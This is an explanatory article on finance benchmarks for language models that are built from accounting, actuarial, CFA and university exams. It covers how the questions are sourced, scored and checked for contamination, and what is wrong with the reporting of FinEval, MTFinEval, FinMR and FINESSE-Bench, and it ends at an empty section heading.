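# Finance benchmarks for language models built from professional and university exams

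## How an exam becomes a test for a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions in ordinary words. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Many benchmarks take their questions from exams for people. MMLU and C-Eval, two widely used general knowledge tests in English and Chinese respectively, do this for dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Since 2023 researchers have also built narrower benchmarks for finance, with questions from the qualifying exams for accountants, actuaries, securities staff and financial planners and from university courses in the same subjects. A benchmark of this kind is an exam-built benchmark, and each separately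 scored question is an item.

### Why exams

Good questions are expensive to write, and exam bodies have already paid for them. In *JFinBench*, a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) give the usual reasons for using exam questions: experts write them, and design them to separate levels of human competence. There is some evidence that exam questions are better written. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against a 19-rule rubric that educators use to spot faults such as ambiguous wording or wrong options that nobody would choose. Questions from student exams broke far fewer rules than questions written by crowdworkers or software. Exams also come with an answer key, which makes marking easy and repeatable.

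An exam's pass mark gives a score a reference point that a home-made quiz lacks, but it is hard to apply to a language model because exam scores are often not simple percentages of correct answers. Candidates for the US accounting exam, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns, need 75 on a scale from 0 to 99, according to the AICPA's *Find answers to frequently asked questions about the CPA Exam* (2021). The Journal of Accountancy reminds candidates that this 75 is not a percentage of correct answers. The investment analysts' exam also uses a scale, and the CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results* gives the pass mark for the first level as 1600 on a scale from 1000 to 1900. The institute's governors set the pass mark on the advice of experts who judge what a just-competent candidate should be able to answer, and statisticians then adjust for the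 difficulty of each version of the exam. The institute does not disclose how many questions a candidate got right.

Researchers who report that a model "passed" have had to choose the passing score themselves. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the threshold from an earlier study, which for the first level is 70 percent overall and at least 60 percent in every topic. The CFA Institute has no minimum for single topics.

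Exams also suit finance because so much of it depends on national rules. The right answer to a question on inheritance tax, for example, depends on the country and the date. The syllabus of a licensing exam follows the country's tax rules, accounting standards and company law, so a benchmark built from the exam papers covers rules that the licensing authority has already judged important. However, a later amendment to the law can make a correct answer wrong, so Sugiura and colleagues put the date of the applicable law into every prompt.

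### The qualifications and the kinds of exam material

Six qualifications recur in these benchmarks. A certified public accountant (CPA) holds a licence to practise accounting and auditing; the US version requires a 16-hour exam in four sections, and Japan and China have their own versions. An actuary uses probability and statistics to price insurance and estimate what a pension fund will owe, and qualifies by passing a professional association's series of exams. A securities representative sells shares, bonds and funds for a broker, and in the United States must pass the exam described on the *Series 7* page of FINRA, which regulates American brokers. A financial planner advises households on pensions, insurance, tax and inheritance. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme examines investment analysts at three levels, moving from separate multiple-choice questions to case studies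 and then to written answers. The Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certificate is for people who measure and control risk in banks and funds. It requires two exam parts and two years of relevant work, according to the *FRM FAQs* from GARP, the association that awards it.

Benchmark makers rarely get all the questions behind such a qualification, so the kind of questions they do get matters. Past papers contain the questions that an exam body set in an earlier sitting. Mock exams imitate a sitting for practice and may come from the exam body, a training company or a publisher. Patel and colleagues used the CFA Institute's own practice material for two levels and a training company's mock papers for the third. Sample questions are small sets that an exam body releases to show candidates the format. The AICPA warns that its sample test is not a complete section and does not determine whether a candidate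 is ready. Textbook exercises mostly drill what the chapter has just taught. Lecturers write university finals for their own courses, so the marks don't follow a national standard, and many of these exams are never released outside the department.

### From paper to score

Benchmark makers first obtain the exam files. Some exam bodies publish their papers as PDFs that anyone can download. Benchmark makers gather other material from web pages, e-books and Word documents, by hand or with a web crawler, a program that collects pages and files from the internet.

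The next step is to extract the text. A PDF mainly records where characters sit on a page, so extraction software tends to run the columns of a balance sheet together. Scanned pages are harder because they are only pictures. Optical character recognition turns them into letters but can misread a digit or flatten an exponent, which ruins a question on compound interest. A person or another program then has to repair the tables and formulas. For *CFinBench*, a large Chinese collection, Nie, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran standard extraction software on their PDFs and e-books. Sugiura and colleagues found that such software destroyed tables, answer forms and figures, so they had a model that reads images transcribe each page instead. They then compared the characters in each transcript with those from ordinary extraction to catch text that the model had skipped or made up.

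Benchmark makers can drop questions with figures, which is easy but changes the exam's mix of topics, since some use more diagrams than others. Or they can keep the figures as images, but then only models that accept images can attempt those questions.

The answer key often sits in a separate file with its own numbering, and a slip of one position matches every later question with the wrong entry. Some benchmark makers also standardise the options at this stage. Nie and colleagues randomly removed surplus wrong options so that every single-choice question had four, which also made the trimmed questions easier to guess.

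The same question may appear in several mock papers, and if the duplicates stay in, one piece of knowledge counts several times. The usual tool for finding duplicates in a large collection is MinHash. It cuts each question into short overlapping strings, converts the strings to numbers with a set of scrambling functions, and keeps the smallest number from each function. The chance that two questions have the same smallest number for a given function equals the proportion of strings they share, so a short list of these numbers for each question is enough to find near-copies without comparing every pair of texts in full.

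People then check the result. One of the makers of *JFinBench* compared every record with its source page, which took roughly two hours per exam. This is practical for a few hundred items, but makers of benchmarks with tens of thousands rely more on automatic filters before human review.

The makers set aside a few questions as worked examples, which do not count towards the score. Researchers can include these examples in the prompt, the text they send to the model. Zero-shot prompting includes none, and few-shot prompting puts a few before the question. The examples show the expected form of an answer and convey some subject matter. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, the score of Baichuan2-13B, a model not trained to follow instructions, rose from 31.5 to 41.5 percent with three examples, while the version with that training gained only about four points. A few models did worse with examples.

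Researchers also decide how much a model may write. Answer-only prompting asks for just the answer, while step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting lets the model write out its reasoning first. Either can be combined with any of the settings above. Patel and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised the score of GPT-4, a model from 2023, by 7.6 points on the first CFA level and 14.2 on the second, but lowered the score of Gemini 3.0 Pro, from late 2025, by about a point on each. Newer models like Gemini 3.0 Pro work through a problem before they answer whether or not the prompt tells them to, so answer-only scores from 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable.

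The last step is to extract the answer and score it. For multiple-choice questions, a short script searches the response for an option letter. Responses in an unexpected form need a second check, because otherwise the score partly reflects how well the model followed the format. Researchers commonly give calculations and essays to a grader model, a second language model that compares the response with the answer key and may give partial credit.

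### Chance level and sampling error

Guessing earns marks on a multiple-choice paper. The chance level is the score to expect from guessing at random, and for *N* items, where item *i* has *k<sub>i</sub>* options and one right answer, it is

$$\text{chance level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k_i}$$

The score expected from guessing depends on the format of the questions. In a hypothetical set of 300 items, of which 200 have four options, 60 have three and 40 are true-or-false, a guesser can expect 50 + 20 + 20 = 90 correct answers, or 30 percent. A model that scores 33 percent on this set has barely beaten chance, though its score would look better against the 25 percent that people tend to assume. The CFA's multiple-choice questions have three options, so guessing yields about 33 percent on them. Questions with several right answers are harder to guess. If an item has five options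 and at least two of them are right, there are 26 possible answers, and a guesser who must pick the exact combination succeeds less than 4 percent of the time.

Luck also enters through the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that the makers could have used. This suits exams well, since the AICPA really does draw each candidate's questions from a pool. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move from one draw to another. For an accuracy *p* on *n* items that are simply right or wrong, it is

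$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model answers 320 of 400 items correctly. Then *p* is 0.8 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76 to 84 percent. If 40 of those items concern tax law and the model also gets 80 percent of them right, the interval for tax law alone is about 68 to 92 percent, and rankings by topic often have this much uncertainty.

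Small leads between models deserve the same suspicion. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question on the same items, which reduces the uncertainty because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Questions that share one case, as in the second CFA level, increase the uncertainty because a model that misreads the case may get all of them wrong. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error corrected for this grouping was three times the simple one. None of these formulas accounts for errors in the answer key or for differences between a mock paper and the real one.

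### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training text includes benchmark questions or answers, so the model's score may reflect memory. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) warned that contamination leads researchers to overestimate models and publish wrong conclusions. Contamination can occur even if the training text doesn't include the benchmark file. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other routes, including blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions.

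Exam questions are exposed on nearly all of these routes, because candidates want to practise. Students post questions, tutors explain them, and websites turn them into flashcards. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for the web text that developers use in training and looked for benchmark questions in it. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80 percent of its 50-character fragments appeared somewhere in the text. In one large training collection, 27.7 percent of a sample of MMLU questions were contaminated. One of them, on what happens when a firm extends its customers' credit from 30 to 60 days to match its competitors, appeared on a web page with the same four options and the correct letter underneath. In the same collection, however, the figure for AGIEval, a benchmark of admission and qualification exams, was 3.1 percent. A search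 for exact matches also misses reworded questions.

It is less certain how much this inflates scores. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for a sample of MMLU questions and found about 45 percent of them. Ten models averaged 85 percent on those questions and 75 percent on the rest. Part of that gap may come from memorization, and part may arise because the most copied questions are standard ones that any student would know. On two other exam-based benchmarks, both in mathematics, the models did slightly worse on the questions that were online. Removing the online questions from all twelve benchmarks did not change the ranking of the ten models. Contamination is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a high score than to doubt a ranking, at least among models from large developers that were all trained on much the same internet text.

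Benchmark makers have a few defences against contamination. They can shuffle the options and reword the questions, as Nie and colleagues did. They can keep a set of held-out questions private and use it only for scoring. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends this, along with checking whether the source material was already in common training text. Or they can use an exam that took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text is said to end. That defence weakens with time, because copies of a new benchmark soon spread across repositories and forums, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out. It also depends on developers declaring their cutoffs accurately, and many declare none.

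### Three sourcing problems

The benchmarks in the following sections face three problems in sourcing questions. Mock questions differ from real ones, web crawlers cannot collect questions that exist only in print, and exam bodies keep much of their material under copyright or never publish it.

Exam bodies try out new questions on real candidates before counting them toward scores. The AICPA includes unscored questions in every exam and uses the data it collects on them in later scoring. Scores on a mock paper are not linked to the official pass mark unless its publisher has done comparable work, and two sets of mock papers for the same exam can differ considerably. Calculations made up 42 percent of the first-level CFA questions in an early study and 22 percent of those that Patel and colleagues used. They attribute the change to a revised syllabus and to variation between mock papers,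 but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Printed papers and internal tests offer some protection from contamination because web crawlers cannot find them. Nie and colleagues took some of their questions from the non-public internal exams of Chinese companies' finance departments. Using these sources requires scanning, correction and slow negotiation for access. The protection is also incomplete where a publisher has sold the same exercises as an e-book.

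The choice of exams depends mostly on copyright and secrecy. Candidates who appeal a failed CPA exam can see the questions they got wrong only at a secure site, with a representative of the licensing board present. Sugiura and colleagues left out Japan's securities analyst exam because its organisers do not publish past papers as official PDFs. Patel and colleagues could not repeat the earlier CFA tests exactly because the questions in one of them remain undisclosed.

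## FinEval: Chinese mock exams, certificate questions and textbook exercises

FinEval, a Chinese benchmark, has all three of these sourcing problems. Researchers at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics built it from practice material for university courses and professional certificates. *FinEval* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which has 4,661 items in 34 subjects. Every item has four options and one right answer, so random guessing would score about 25 percent.

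| Category | Subjects | Items | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 10 | 1,265 | investments, insurance, central banking |
| Economy | 7 | 874 | microeconomics, statistics, public finance |
| Accounting | 10 | 1,180 | auditing, tax law, cost accounting |
| Certificate | 7 | 1,342 | banking (420 items), funds, futures, securities, actuary, CPA, management accountant |

The team later expanded the benchmark with partners at other universities, banks and technology companies. The new version, described in the conference paper *FinEval* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025), has 8,351 items. The original 4,661 became the "academic" part, the only part that comes from exams and textbooks. The new items include 1,434 on industry tasks such as summarising financial news, 1,640 on security (mostly computer security) and 616 on agent tasks, in which a model plans a job or chooses software tools.

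One accounting question in FinEval, for example, requires candidates to calculate a company's equity at the end of 2020. The company starts 2015 with 20 million yuan of equity, loses 2 million that year and 3 million the next, breaks even for three years, and earns 8 million before tax in 2020. The tax rate is 25 percent. The company puts a tenth of its net profit into a legal reserve, and its directors have proposed a dividend of half a million that the shareholders have not yet considered. Chinese companies can generally set a loss against the profits of the next five years, so this one pays tax on only 3 million. Its equity is 20 − 5 + 8 − 0.75 = 22.25 million. The reserve only moves money within equity, and the dividend doesn't reduce equity until shareholders approve it. The wrong options include 23 million, which results from forgetting the tax, and 21.75 million, which results from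 subtracting the dividend.

Other items are much easier than their labels suggest. One sample item for the Chinese actuarial exams, on the project page *Welcome to FinEval*, is elementary economics, although Zhang and colleagues single out those exams as needing very advanced reasoning. A man gives up a job that pays 1,000 yuan a month and puts 100,000 yuan of savings, which earned 1 percent a month, into his own business. His monthly opportunity cost is the lost wage plus the lost interest, or 2,000 yuan. Actuaries do study economics, but a score on FinEval's actuarial subject is not a score on actuarial mathematics.

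### Two accounts of the sources

In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues write that most of the questions came from publicly available mock exams. Some came from the printed books of leading Chinese universities, which students had shared openly, and a few certificate questions came from printed mock papers that a web crawler could not easily find. Elsewhere in the paper, they also list past exam questions as a source. They don't give the number of questions from each source.

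Certificate questions account for only 29 percent of FinEval's items, so if mock exams supplied most of the questions, many of those exams must have covered university subjects. Some of the accounting items classed as university material are probably practice questions for China's CPA exam. FinEval's accounting category includes "Corporate Strategy and Risk Management", which is the name of a paper in that exam, as well as auditing, tax law and economic law, which the exam also covers.

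Guo and colleagues give a shorter account in 2025, writing that the academic data come mainly from publicly accessible mock exams and from questions adapted from certification exams or printed textbooks. They no longer mention the students who shared the books or the printed mock papers. Each of the 34 subjects has the same number of items as in 2023, so this seems to be a new description of the same collection.

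Whether a question came from a printed paper or a downloadable file matters for contamination. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues presented mock exams as an advantage because they are hard to scrape from the web. That may hold for the few questions from printed papers, but the argument is weak for material that anyone can download. The questions circulate widely enough that Nie and colleagues had to remove FinEval duplicates from CFinBench.

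FinEval's own release adds somewhat to the risk that models have trained on its questions. Zhang and colleagues published the answers to 1,321 items for use as worked examples and in practice runs, and withheld the answers to the other 3,340. Anyone who wants an official score uploads answers for the team to mark. This keeps the official key to those items out of training data, but the questions are public, and a developer could have a strong model answer them and train on the result. Some developers take precautions. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025), for example, reports removing training items that overlapped with its evaluation benchmarks, which include FinEval.

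### Adaptation, checking and copyright

Most of the material was in PDF files. The team converted each question to a structured format by hand, cut or edited the options so that each question had four, and retyped formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that represents mathematics as plain text. For five questions in each subject, a model drafted worked solutions for use in few-shot prompts, and the team corrected them against textbooks.

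Guo and colleagues describe the checking in more detail than the 2023 paper does. Eight postgraduates with backgrounds in statistics and finance collected and adapted the questions. Three financial experts reviewed every item, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed, sending the rest back for more work. That rule is strict for a collection of thousands of questions, though the paper doesn't report how often the experts disagreed.

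The reviewers missed at least one error in the agent part. In one question, a firm invests 1 million yuan, including 400,000 for labour, with a rate of surplus value of 100 percent, and the model must find its average profit rate. In Marxist economics, which Chinese students learn as political economy, the rate of surplus value is the ratio of surplus value to wages. Surplus value is therefore 400,000 yuan, and dividing it by the whole investment gives a profit rate of 40 percent. GPT-4o gave this answer, but the answer key has 80 percent because it adds a 400,000-yuan "appreciation" of fixed capital that the question never mentions. Zhang and colleagues print the exchange in the late-2024 revision of their preprint as an example of GPT-4o's faulty reasoning. GPT-4o had also drafted the answer keys for the agent part, and experts reviewed them. The academic items came from published exercises,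 which usually have their own answers, so this mistake is little evidence of how many of their keys are wrong. It does show that several rounds of expert review can miss an obvious error.

Guo and colleagues write that finance professionals gathered and adapted all the data, "ensuring there are no copyright or other issues". The claim is weak. In China, as in most countries, the right to adapt a work belongs to the copyright owner, so adapting a question still requires permission. Copyright protects the wording of a question, not the tax rule it tests, so a newly written question on the same rule would be safe. But dropping an option and retyping a formula leave most of the wording intact. Guo and colleagues claim a complete rewrite only for the industry questions, and they name no publisher or licence for the academic sources. Students had already shared the books, but they didn't own the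 rights either. This leaves open whether others can safely redistribute the questions.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 GPT-4 was the only model to come close to 70 percent. By late 2024 the team had tested 19 models, using only about a fifth of the items because funds were limited. With zero-shot prompting, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on the academic part with 73.9 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 71.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, with 69.7. The scores of Claude and GPT-4o are consistent with a test of 27 questions in each subject, or 918 in all. If so, Claude's 95 percent interval runs from about 71 to 77 percent, and its lead over GPT-4o is only 22 questions.

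The results by category support the point that much of finance depends on national rules. Claude scored almost 12 points higher than Qwen in economics, where textbooks are much the same everywhere, but about 3 points lower in accounting, which includes Chinese tax and company law.

With step-by-step prompting, Qwen's score rose to 76.5 percent, the highest academic result in any of the four prompt settings, against 74.4 for Claude. But the comparison is doubtful. GPT-4o's figures with step-by-step prompting match its figures with five worked examples to the decimal in every category, and so do those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's match in all but one. Separate runs would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the team may have copied these rows from one table to the other. The tables contain at least one other error. They list a zero-shot average of 54.7 percent for InternLM2.5-20B,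 a Chinese open-weight model, although its four category scores all lie between 59.8 and 64.9. The main ranking uses the same wrong average, which puts the model several places too low.

An undated table on the project page gives newer scores for nine models, mostly from 2025. It also includes results for a "rigour" test, which checks whether a model sticks to the facts it is given, for instance when calculating a fund's annual return from supplied product notes.

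| Model | Academic part (%) | Rigour test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finix-CI-72B (Ant Group) | 89.2 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 87.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 86.4 | 71.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| InternLM3-8B | 83.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 80.6 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 80.6 |

Scores near 90 percent leave little room to tell strong models apart, especially if some of the remaining errors are in the answer key. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by almost 7 points. The small InternLM3-8B beat GPT-4o by more than 9 points on the academic part but scored barely half as much as GPT-4o on rigour. Its makers may have trained it on more Chinese study material, which would be legitimate, or some of that material may have included FinEval's questions. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation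 is right. Either way, the academic score is a poor guide to how carefully this model handles the facts it is given.

### The comparison with people

Guo and colleagues also gave some of FinEval's questions to people, which few benchmark makers do. Three undergraduates with no background in finance or security scored 35.1 percent on academic questions, and specialists scored 84.9 percent. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models now do better than ordinary people but still worse than experts.

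The people answered a total of 260 questions from the academic and security parts, while the models' scores come from roughly 1,200 questions in those parts. The comparison table evidently reuses the models' scores from the main results, since all twelve scores for its six models are identical to the ones there.

How much this matters depends on what Guo and colleagues meant when they wrote that they chose "relatively easier multiple-choice questions" for the contest. If they picked the easier items, the specialists had an easier test than the models, and their 11-point lead over Claude is too large by an unknown amount. But the sentence may only mean that multiple-choice questions are easier than FinEval's open-ended ones. In that case the 260 questions could be an ordinary sample, and the comparison would be rough but fair. The models' answers to those 260 questions would settle it, and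 the team must already have them if it drew the questions from the main test, as the paper suggests.

The two versions of the paper also differ on who the specialists were. In the revised preprint, finance PhD students answered the academic questions, and security specialists with over five years' experience answered the security ones. In the conference paper, three finance professionals with over five years' experience answered both sets. The scores are the same in both versions, 84.9 and 86.8 percent. The preprint's account is more plausible, because the security questions cover topics such as malware and breaking into computer systems, and finance professionals would be unlikely to score so high on them.

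The test would be small even with the right people and the right questions. If half of the 260 questions were academic, the specialists' score of 84.9 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 79 to 91 percent. The undergraduates' 35.1 percent is only about ten points above chance, so beating them is a low bar. Four models in the newer table score above 84.9 percent on the academic part, probably on a harder or at least a different set of questions. The best models of 2025 had therefore probably caught up with the specialists on academic questions, though nobody has tested the two groups on the same exam.

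### FinanceIQ

Du Xiaoman, a financial technology company, released a second Chinese collection, FinanceIQ, in September 2023. The company also develops XuanYuan, one of the finance-tuned models in the FinEval tests. FinanceIQ has 7,173 single-choice questions, more than five times as many as FinEval's certificate category. They fall under ten broad headings, one of them actuarial, and Nie and colleagues count 36 narrower categories.

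Guo and colleagues cite FinanceIQ as a test of financial knowledge and criticise it for leaving out practical tasks, but they don't discuss where its questions came from. Its size and headings don't show whether the questions are past papers, mock exams or textbook exercises, or how many also appear in FinEval. Both benchmarks draw on the same national qualifications, so some overlap is likely, and good scores on both may not be independent evidence of a model's financial knowledge.

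## MTFinEval, FinMR and FINESSE-Bench: university papers and teaching material

*MTFinEval* (Liu and Jin, 2024) describes a Chinese benchmark of 360 questions, which the two researchers, at Beihang University in Beijing, typed in by hand from college textbooks and exam papers. Most of FinEval's questions came from files that anyone could download. MTFinEval covers macroeconomics, microeconomics, accounting, management, e-commerce and strategic management, and each subject has single-choice, multiple-answer and true-or-false questions. Six economists checked the wording and the answers for $3 a question. When a question looked doubtful, all six discussed it and either agreed on an answer or dropped it.

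### What copying from print gains and costs

Typing questions from printed books gives them some protection from web crawlers. Liu and Jin don't claim this advantage for MTFinEval, and they don't name the books, so readers can't check which are also available as e-books, as many textbooks are. For *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) crawled the web for textbook PDFs, kept 12,800, and used language models to extract questions and answers as training data. Only 158 of the books were on economics, and they yielded 1,725 usable questions. Fan and colleagues then removed a quarter of these because a model judged them to be rewordings of questions in public benchmarks such as MMLU. They removed only 4 percent of the mathematics questions for this reason. English economics exercises evidently overlap substantially with benchmark questions, and those in a popular Chinese textbook may overlap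 just as much.

Typing in the questions kept MTFinEval small. Its scores move in steps of 1.67 points, which is consistent with 60 questions per subject. Qwen2-7B, the best model overall, scored 55 percent in macroeconomics, or 33 out of 60. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60) = 0.064, or 6.4 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 42 to 68 percent. Liu and Jin credit GLM-4-9B with a robust grasp of economic trends because of its macroeconomics score. It got 32 questions right, compared with 33 for Qwen2-7B and 34 for Google's Gemma-2-9B, and these differences are too small to rank the three models. The test can detect larger differences. Qwen2-7B scored 80 percent in accounting, with an interval of about 70 to 90, so it probably did better on these accounting questions than on the macroeconomics ones.

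Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, or 240 per subject and 1,440 in all. Reviewing each question once at $3 would cost $4,320, so paying reviewers is probably a smaller obstacle than finding and typing the questions.

Liu and Jin tested nine open-weight models, none with more than 9 billion parameters, and told them to return only the answer. Overall scores ran from 35 to 63 percent. Liu and Jin write that these poor results prove the benchmark successful, but that doesn't follow, because mistakes in the answer key or a ban on written reasoning would also lower scores. The models were also small even by 2024 standards, and testing a large model would have shown whether the questions were hard or the models weak.

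### FinMR: final exams from a document-sharing site

*FinMR* (Deng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,200 English multiple-choice questions in 15 topics. Every question includes at least one chart, table, diagram or other image. The questions come from past final exams on StuDocu, a website where students share course documents. The researchers looked for exams from business schools that work with the CFA and FRM programmes.

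Four master's students and two PhD students prepared the questions. They extracted the text and images from the collected documents with Mathpix, a program that converts pages into text and formulas. Mathpix sometimes put images out of order, so four annotators checked that each question had the right image, options, answer and explanation. They sharpened blurry images with image-generation software, which can alter digits in a chart, and Deng and colleagues describe no check for that. GPT-4o then labelled each question by topic, difficulty and type (calculation or professional knowledge). Finally, the two PhD students reviewed the explanations and expanded those that lacked detail, and the collection shrank from 4,470 questions to 3,200.

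FinMR's exclusions make it an unrepresentative sample of university finals. Deng and colleagues dropped questions that lacked a proper explanation, had images in the options, allowed several right answers or contained languages other than English. FinMR also has no text-only questions. Requiring an explanation makes the answer key easier to check, because a reviewer can follow the reasoning. But it also favours exam papers that circulate with worked solutions, and a model trained on one of those has seen the method as well as the answer. Lecturers may not have written all the solutions, since some of the material on document-sharing sites is students' own work.

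Some of the papers may not be university finals. Several topics, such as "Liquidity and Treasury Risk" and "Valuation and Risk Models", share their names with parts of the FRM syllabus. GPT-4o assigned the topics, so the names are weak evidence, but students may well have uploaded FRM practice papers alongside their finals.

Deng and colleagues set aside 640 questions for testing and let the models reason step by step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.8 percent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53.9 and GPT-4o 50.0. Models that can't read images worked from captions GPT-4o wrote, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1, scored 45.8. LLaVA-NEXT-72B, an open-weight model, scored 16.7 percent, less than random guessing would score on questions with five or fewer options. It often repeated itself without reaching an answer, which partly explains its low score.

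Two instructors who had prepared CFA and FRM candidates for over a decade scored 91 and 86 percent on 200 randomly chosen questions. Their lead of about 34 points over Gemini is far too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't come only from financial knowledge. Deng and colleagues traced 73 percent of the models' errors to misread images, and GPT-4o scored 67.9 percent on tables but only 41.0 percent on diagrams.

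The more detailed results are less reliable. Deng and colleagues conclude that calculation is harder for models than professional knowledge, citing DeepSeek-R1's scores of 42.2 percent on calculation questions and 48.5 percent on knowledge questions. These figures are almost certainly swapped. DeepSeek-R1's overall score of 44.8 percent is closer to 42.2, so the larger group of questions must have produced the lower score, and there are more knowledge questions than calculation questions. Claude's scores of 42.9 percent on calculation and 61.8 percent on knowledge do support the conclusion.

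The topic scores have a similar problem. Deng and colleagues write that they put a fifth of each topic's questions in the test set, which would give about 53 on financial reporting and 24 on market risk. Most of the published scores are instead consistent with 9 questions on financial reporting and 120 on market risk, though the whole collection has only 121 market risk questions. Either the columns have the wrong headings or the team divided the questions differently.

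### How private is an uploaded exam?

A final exam that never left the department would be an excellent held-out question set, but it is no longer held out once someone uploads it. Times Higher Education's *StuDocu* (2021) reported that lecturers had found their slides and test questions on the site, posted without their consent. Users could read some material free but had to pay or upload documents to see the rest. The site then had 4 million documents. Tech.eu's *How Studocu Is Redefining Exam Prep With AI* (2026), a sponsored article, gives the company's figures as over 50 million documents and 60 million monthly users.

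StuDocu and similar sites are harder for crawlers to access than for students. In *Pay to Win*, Ruffin, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected titles, dates and similar details for about 227,000 documents on StuDocu and two rival sites. This took six months, partly because the sites use puzzles to block automated visitors. A paywall also keeps out simple crawlers.

But exam papers do end up in crawled text. Wilkening, Moured and colleagues (2024), in *ACCSAMS*, searched eight releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. They found 900 exams in English and 1,293 in German, including 299 in economics. They looked only for PDFs with "exam" or its German equivalent in the web address, so they must have missed many more. Training collections also include document-sharing sites. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists Scribd, where users upload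 books and papers, among the 25 largest sources in one widely used collection.

A final on StuDocu is therefore probably less exposed than a PDF on an open course page, but there is no good reason to treat it as unseen. Deng and colleagues added to the exposure by publishing FinMR's data, including 2,560 questions meant for training. They split the questions at random within topics, so questions from the same exam paper can fall in both the training and test sets, and a model may already have been trained on the case behind a test question.

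Lecturers' rights are another problem. Ruffin and colleagues explain that American instructors can generally claim copyright in exams they wrote, but must find each document on the sites and request its removal themselves. Deng and colleagues don't mention permission. A lecturer who gets an exam taken off StuDocu would still have to find its questions in FinMR and request their removal separately.

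### FINESSE-Bench: questions without a record of their origin

For FinMR one can at least name the website. Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues (2026), in *FINESSE-Bench*, collected 3,993 questions from public web pages, teaching materials, practice problems and olympiads, and they acknowledge that they didn't fully document where individual questions came from. The authors work at Lime FinTech, a financial technology company. Their collection has eight parts:

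- 1,680 "CFA-like" questions at three levels
- 1,032 questions modelled on two certificates in technical analysis, the attempt to predict prices from charts of past trading
- 957 practical problems on trading and derivatives
- 324 problems in Russian in the style of student olympiads, covering economics, financial mathematics and game theory

A "CFA-like" question may come from the CFA Institute's practice material, a training company's mock paper or an anonymous web page, and without a record of its origin, nobody can tell which. Its answer might be official or a stranger's guess. Nobody can check whether the question follows the current syllabus or whether it first appeared before a model's knowledge cutoff. Researchers can search for copies online or in other benchmarks, but finding none doesn't prove that a question is new.

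Copyright is equally hard to trace. Stanishevskii and colleagues released the questions for non-commercial use and promise to remove disputed ones on request, so a rights holder has to notice the copying first. Each removal would change the test slightly, so scores from before and after would not be strictly comparable.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a selection of models.

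| Model | CFA-like 1 | CFA-like 2 | CFA-like 3 | Russian olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 89.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 84.9 |
| GLM-5 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 80.2 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 57.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 79.3 |
| Fin-R1 (finance-tuned) | 69.7 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 45.4 |
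| GigaChat3-10B | 49.1 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 39.2 |

Stanishevskii and colleagues present the three CFA-like levels as increasingly difficult. Every model they compared did worse on the third level than on the first, but the strongest models did slightly better on the second than on the first. The missing record makes these results hard to interpret, because first-level questions may be easier or there may be more copies of them online. The third-level questions also average almost 4,000 characters, against about 350 for the first level, and they are all multiple-choice, whereas the real third level includes written answers. The drop in scores may therefore have as much to do with long case studies as with expert judgement.

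GPT-5.4 scored 14 points below its predecessor GPT-5.2 on the first level, but only about one point below it on older public benchmarks about company reports. A newer model from the same developer is unlikely to be that much worse at finance, so the cause may be its settings or the form of its answers. GPT-5.2 also graded every answer, including its own and the multiple-choice answers that a script could have marked.

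If the answer key is wrong on a question, strong models should all miss that question. No third-level question was missed by all 57 models, and fewer than 1 percent of first-level questions were. This is weak evidence that the key is correct, because with only a few options some of the weaker models would match a wrong answer by luck.

### Writing new questions from textbooks

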